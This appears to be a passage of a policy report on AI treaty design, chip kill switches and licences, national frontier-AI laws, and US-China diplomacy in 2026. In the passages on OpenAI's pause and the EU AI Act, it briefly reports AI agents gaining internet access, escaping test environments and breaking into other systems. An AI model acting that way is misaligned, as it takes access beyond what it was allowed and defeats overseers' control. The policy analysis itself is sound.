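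MAIM and the MIRI draft are less opposed than they seem. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the members of an AI treaty should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Article XII of the draft puts that view into treaty language. The draft's FLOP limits would also give MAIM the clear line it lacks, and its inspectors would reduce false alarms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for their part, argue that a moratorium could not be enforced without verification and the threat of force. The MIRI draft provides for both, although its checks are weakest at military sites.

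One extension of MAIM would share the power to stop dangerous projects among many states. It would work alongside the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, a proposed body that would hold most of the world's frontier chips. If about 30% of the members agreed, they could switch off a suspicious data centre remotely, and individual states would keep the option of a military strike. No single power could protect its own project with a veto. But unlike the original MAIM, this version needs a very ambitious agreement, because governments would first have to hand over their chips.

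### Switching chips off

Switching off the chips would be a much safer way to stop a forbidden training run than a missile strike. Scher and colleagues mention two designs that the treaty's members could add. With mutual kill switches, American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's data centres, and either country could permanently disable the other's chips. With joint licences, new chips would keep working only as long as several governments regularly renewed their permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a licence that requires a chip to regularly obtain a new cryptographic signature. The chip stops working if the signature does not arrive or if it detects tampering.

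A kill switch acts at once, but it would also be a powerful weapon. One government could use it at the start of a war to cripple the other's hospitals, banks and armed forces, and a hacker who obtained the codes could do the same. Mistaken shutdowns would also be common if either side could act alone. If each wrongly favoured a shutdown in 10% of disputes, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so in 19% of them. Under the 30% rule, if there were ten member states with the same independent error rate, at least three would wrongly favour a shutdown in about 7% of disputes.

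Expiring licences are less dangerous because nobody has to send a destructive command, and the chips can start again once the dispute is over. But a company can go on training until its last licence expires. The table shows how much computation a cluster could perform before then, at the speed assumed for the register.

| H100s in the cluster | 35 seconds | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
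| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²² | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

With monthly licences, even 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before the licences expired. Daily licences would be short enough for 10,000 chips, but a cluster of 100,000 would need a new one at least every two and a half hours. The shorter the licence, the more harm a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could do to ordinary users. Governments could reduce this harm by letting chips without a valid licence keep running finished models but not train new ones, if engineers can enforce that distinction securely.

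Both designs depend on chips that a hostile government cannot modify, but today's chips do not meet that standard. A country that makes its own chips could also leave out the lock. Scher and colleagues also mention placing important data centres in third countries, where they could be confiscated or destroyed if a member withdrew from the treaty. The host country would need to be independent enough to resist pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

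OpenAI's existing system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, as the table shows. This would quickly disrupt reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own output, but it might not stop pre-training, which can continue without output. OpenAI also controls the system, so an inspector would have to ask its staff to halt a run.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking measures such as slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a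 pause.

These pauses weaken the claim that a leading company cannot interrupt its work without ruinous losses. But they are poor evidence about enforcement, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart. Under a treaty, the order to stop would come from outside the company, perhaps prompted by a rival government, and the company might have to wait months to resume.

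## How national law and diplomacy could lead to a treaty

A treaty binds governments, so each government also needs a national law to stop a company from starting a training run. In 2026, most of the argument over approval was about such laws.

### From a treaty duty to a licence condition

A treaty can bind companies through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Each member must forbid people on its territory to make chemical weapons, punish those who do, and set up a national authority to deal with the convention's inspectors. The United States ratified the convention in 1997, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry it out. If an American chemical company turns inspectors away, officials can ask a judge for a warrant. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. The convention contains no such exception, so a national law can weaken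 the treaty it is meant to carry out.

To implement MIRI's draft treaty, Congress would have to make it an offence to train a model above the approval threshold without a licence, and choose a regulator to issue licences. Each licence would specify the chips, the maximum FLOP and the approved version of the code. The company would have to admit inspectors, and could start training only after both the American and Chinese inspectors had signed off. If the treaty's technical body ordered a pause, the regulator would suspend the licence.

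Some of these parts exist, but the licence to train is missing. American officials control chip exports, and several governments have institutes that test models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.

### European and Chinese rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies book computing power in advance, so they often know before training begins that a model will cross the threshold, but they can start training without waiting for an answer. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict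 a model's sale.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption became important after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies anyway. The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the lawyers are right, a company could largely avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model for internal research.

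Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can withhold registration, so the filing works much like a permit. The assessment focuses on forbidden content, especially political content, and the rules exempt research and services that the Chinese public cannot use. Chinese officials therefore have experience approving AI products, but these rules do not require companies to get permission to train a model.

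### American laws and bills

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It does not need approval to train or release a model.

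CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus and notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is milder. It would have CAISI test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the testing requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

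By then Congress had a more ambitious text, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have auditors licensed by CAISI look for critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, could count an event as such an incident even if nobody was harmed. Violations would cost $1 million each, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. In July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

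*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals that existed by December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before an advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

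Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capability, or the inputs to their development. Computing power is such an input, so this is the closest of the three to a compute cap. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) stresses a narrower power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

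That emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

Other politicians want a way to stop a model that has already gone wrong. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Such a switch would act only after a model had been trained. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named after the same idea.

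California's legislators went further on 7 December. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier AI research, including training, from April 2027. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. After finishing a model, they would also have to wait before using it to automate research. Because the cap applies to a share, a company that doubled its chips could still double its research. But *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the bill could also lead to direct limits on capability and on how fast it grows. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

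| Law or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Before or during training | Main duty at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notification | Reduce risks of models on the market; report incidents |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | None | Assessment and filing before public release |
| California SB 53 | In force | None for a particular run | Report at release; report incidents |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Periodic assessments of progress | Test before release, without power to block |
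| FRONTIER, revised | House bill | No binding federal standards | Independent checks; government can block a model |
| MONITOR | Senate bill | No licence to train | Licence before release |
| SAFE AI | House discussion draft | Possible limits on inputs and growth | Tests before internal or public use; emergency stop |
| California SB 27 | State bill | Cap on share of computing power for research | Wait before using a new model for research |

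None of the eight would make a company apply for permission to start a particular training run. Sponsors must reintroduce any of the federal bills that have not passed before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The Great American AI Act, which could still return, would override state laws on model development for three years, and could therefore conflict with California's proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought the override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

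### Constitutional limits on an American permit

An American company that was refused a training permit would probably sue. It could argue that the permit rule is a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official approval before speaking. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that licensing rules for exporting encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint on the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The government could reply that training a model is an industrial process, and that a permit rule restricts the use of chips rather than publication. That argument seems sound for training, but it would be weaker for a rule against publishing a model's weights.

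If courts did apply the speech cases, a permit system would need the safeguards that the Supreme Court required of film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and a judge had to be able to review the decision promptly. The MIRI draft includes none of these safeguards.

Inspections raise a separate problem because the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search business premises, with an exception for closely regulated industries. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had placed only four industries in that category, including liquor sales and mining. Congress could avoid a dispute over whether the exception applies by providing for warrants, as it did for chemical plants.

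The regulator would also need clear powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A president therefore probably could not base a general training permit on an old statute. Congress could create the permit in a new law, but it would have to give the regulator some principle to follow when setting limits such as those in the SAFE AI Act.

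Foreign vetoes would be harder to defend. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did not become enforceable American law on their own. By the same reasoning, if the Director-General of an AI treaty lowered a FLOP threshold, the new threshold would not bind an American company until an American agency adopted it. The safest design would probably leave the formal decision to an American regulator and allow it to refuse a licence if China has not signed off.

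The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators who vote support it. The Chemical Weapons Convention received 74 votes in 1997, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests received only 48 in 1999. A president can sometimes ask both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities instead, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for the first agreement limiting strategic missiles.

### Diplomacy in 2026

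Aguirre recounts that AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of this obliged any state to act, and President Trump rejected any international scheme.

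Trump sounded more open to domestic rules in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. The administration is therefore increasing its oversight of American companies while refusing to share that oversight with other countries.

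The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have at least agreed to talk. An AI dialogue was among the main results of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time. An earlier round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

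Experts disagree about what the new talks should attempt. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges both governments to discuss the speed of AI development at a meeting planned for September. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* prefers regular exchanges of safety practices to negotiation, and R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against any enforceable limit. R Street cites the Cold War hotline as a model for talks that stop short of arms control. But the hotline did not rule out arms control. Washington and Moscow agreed on it in June 1963 and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests that August.

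### Six stages towards the MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues describe how such talks could lead to their full treaty, but they call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They give up certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and funding research on verification.

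In the second stage, officials set up secure channels and make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location of data centres. They keep weights and algorithms secret, but notify each other before major training runs and deployments. In the third stage, they negotiate the limits, test the checks on chips and bring in other countries. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. The world spends the fifth on alignment research and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power, and builds superintelligence safely in the sixth.

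By December 2026 the two countries had completed only small parts of the first stage. The second stage depends on national law, because the US government cannot tell the Chinese government about training runs that American companies do not have to report. Requiring companies to notify the government before a large run would therefore be a useful first step, even for people who oppose permits.

The step from the second stage to the third is much larger than the one before it. Governments that had only exchanged information would have to agree to stop training frontier models. Growing alarm might persuade them, but a long exchange of reassuring reports could make them less willing. Delay also makes the later stages harder, since more chips spread around the world every year and secret state facilities become more likely.

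Scher and colleagues also list steps governments could take without waiting for a summit. These include hotlines between American and Chinese officials, research on tamper-resistant chips, and sharing the locations of large data centres with other countries.

### One treaty or several

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from AI companies demand urgent international legal work. That work could produce several treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier web version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, anticipates that different treaties would cover different parts of its proposal.

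Nuclear arms control grew in this way. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* lists separate agreements on tests, proliferation, missiles and the protection of nuclear material, and describes them as the best parallel for AI. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted about seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept only three. They compromised on a first agreement that banned all except underground tests, because each side could detect the banned kinds from a distance. The treaty took effect within ten weeks of being signed.

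Under the compromise, the two countries still carried out more than 1,000 further tests underground, and the comprehensive ban that states signed in 1996 is still not in force. States could also agree quickly on an AI agreement that covered only large, visible data centres, but secret or smaller projects could continue outside it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a pact between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance as a test case. Each extra check may expose secrets, and measures that protect those secrets leave doubt about compliance. Opponents at home can then use that doubt to demand more checks. A modest first agreement may reduce this problem, because the parties lose less if one of them cheats.

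*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that governments controlled the nuclear weapons they negotiated about, while private companies own most frontier AI. An AI treaty therefore depends more on national licensing than the nuclear treaties did.

States could also start with a framework convention, in which they first accept general duties and later fill in the details through protocols (Villalobos and Maas, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, 2024). This worked quickly for the ozone layer, where a 1985 convention led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The 1992 climate convention has produced results much more slowly. To avoid such a delay, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, proposes drafting protocols on the most urgent issues alongside the convention.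 An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, recommends a framework convention for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed.

States that join a framework convention can usually decline later protocols they dislike. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the governing council can amend the treaty by consensus, and the amendment takes effect for every member. Members outside the council would be able to comment at conferences every three years. The MIRI rule is faster, but governments have more reason to join a framework convention if they know they can decline later protocols.

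*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* favours separate agreements on well-defined problems, such as autonomous weapons, because states are more likely to agree when they have less to bargain over. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to restrain a company training a general-purpose model.

### Distrust between rivals

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, believes that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. By contrast, CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Either attitude would make talks difficult, but inspections could deal with a partner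 that intends to cheat, while one that fears a trap needs evidence that the limits apply equally.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But this depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3 points and racing alone at 5, and a disaster would take 20 points from each. If a race by one side carries a 15% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 5 − (0.15 × 20) = 2 points, less than the 3 from restraint. At a 5% risk it is worth 4, so each side is tempted to race.

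Even at the higher risk, a government that expects its rival to race may race too. Holding back would be worth 0 − 3 = −3 points. If joining in raised the risk from 15% to 18%, racing would be worth 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, which is slightly better. Holding back is then rational only for a government that trusts its rival to do the same, so verification matters as much as shared fear. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) maintains that states can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Such checks are still weakest against secret projects.

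### Lost benefits and protection for incumbents

Advanced AI could speed up medical research, and a halt would delay that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that he entered AI because it seemed the best way to accelerate work on major diseases. He thinks the risk depends on how developers build AI, so how they build it matters as much as whether they do. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using existing models and specialised medical systems.

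The disagreement over a halt depends largely on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. As a rough calculation, if a ten-year halt cut that risk from 10% to 5%, it would save about 410 million of today's 8.2 billion people on average. To outweigh that, the AI it delayed would have had to prevent 41 million deaths a year, about two-thirds of all deaths. If the halt cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, preventing 820,000 deaths a year would be enough, which better medicine might plausibly achieve. People who reject a halt often doubt that the risk is large or that a treaty would reduce it much.

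Permits can also protect large companies from competition. An application that costs $5 million adds 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar project but 50% to that of a $10 million one. Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms, as the Great American AI Act does by covering only developers with revenue above $50 million. The objection is strongest against licensing frontier models, because large companies could afford the licences. It is weaker against the MIRI draft's ban, which would stop those companies' main line of research.

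### Alternatives to a permit

Some critics would rather make developers liable for the harm they cause. This lets companies decide how to reduce risk, and it doesn't require officials to predict what a model will do. But a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for moderate disasters, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

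Others want private organisations to check AI models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a press release on Capitol Releases, supports a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes, because he argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Competition might also reward lenient verifiers, as it rewarded lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups therefore asked the Senate to require independent audits and let the government set binding standards. Companies have pressed for weaker rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

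Defensive technology, such as better vaccines and more secure software, would be useful under any policy, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence, and AI may learn to attack computer networks before anyone has secured them. They also reject the argument that AI could do the alignment research quickly enough for a short pause to suffice. Early AGI might be unable to solve the problem, and developers would have to trust its work before they knew how to make it trustworthy. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on automated research, but it does not show that a halt must last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially.

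### Public support

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Hashim and colleagues note that a poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

These results make national limits easier to pass, but they are weaker evidence that people would support a treaty. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or to a permit system that restricts university research. A more useful poll would describe these conditions and ask whether people would accept them if China did too.
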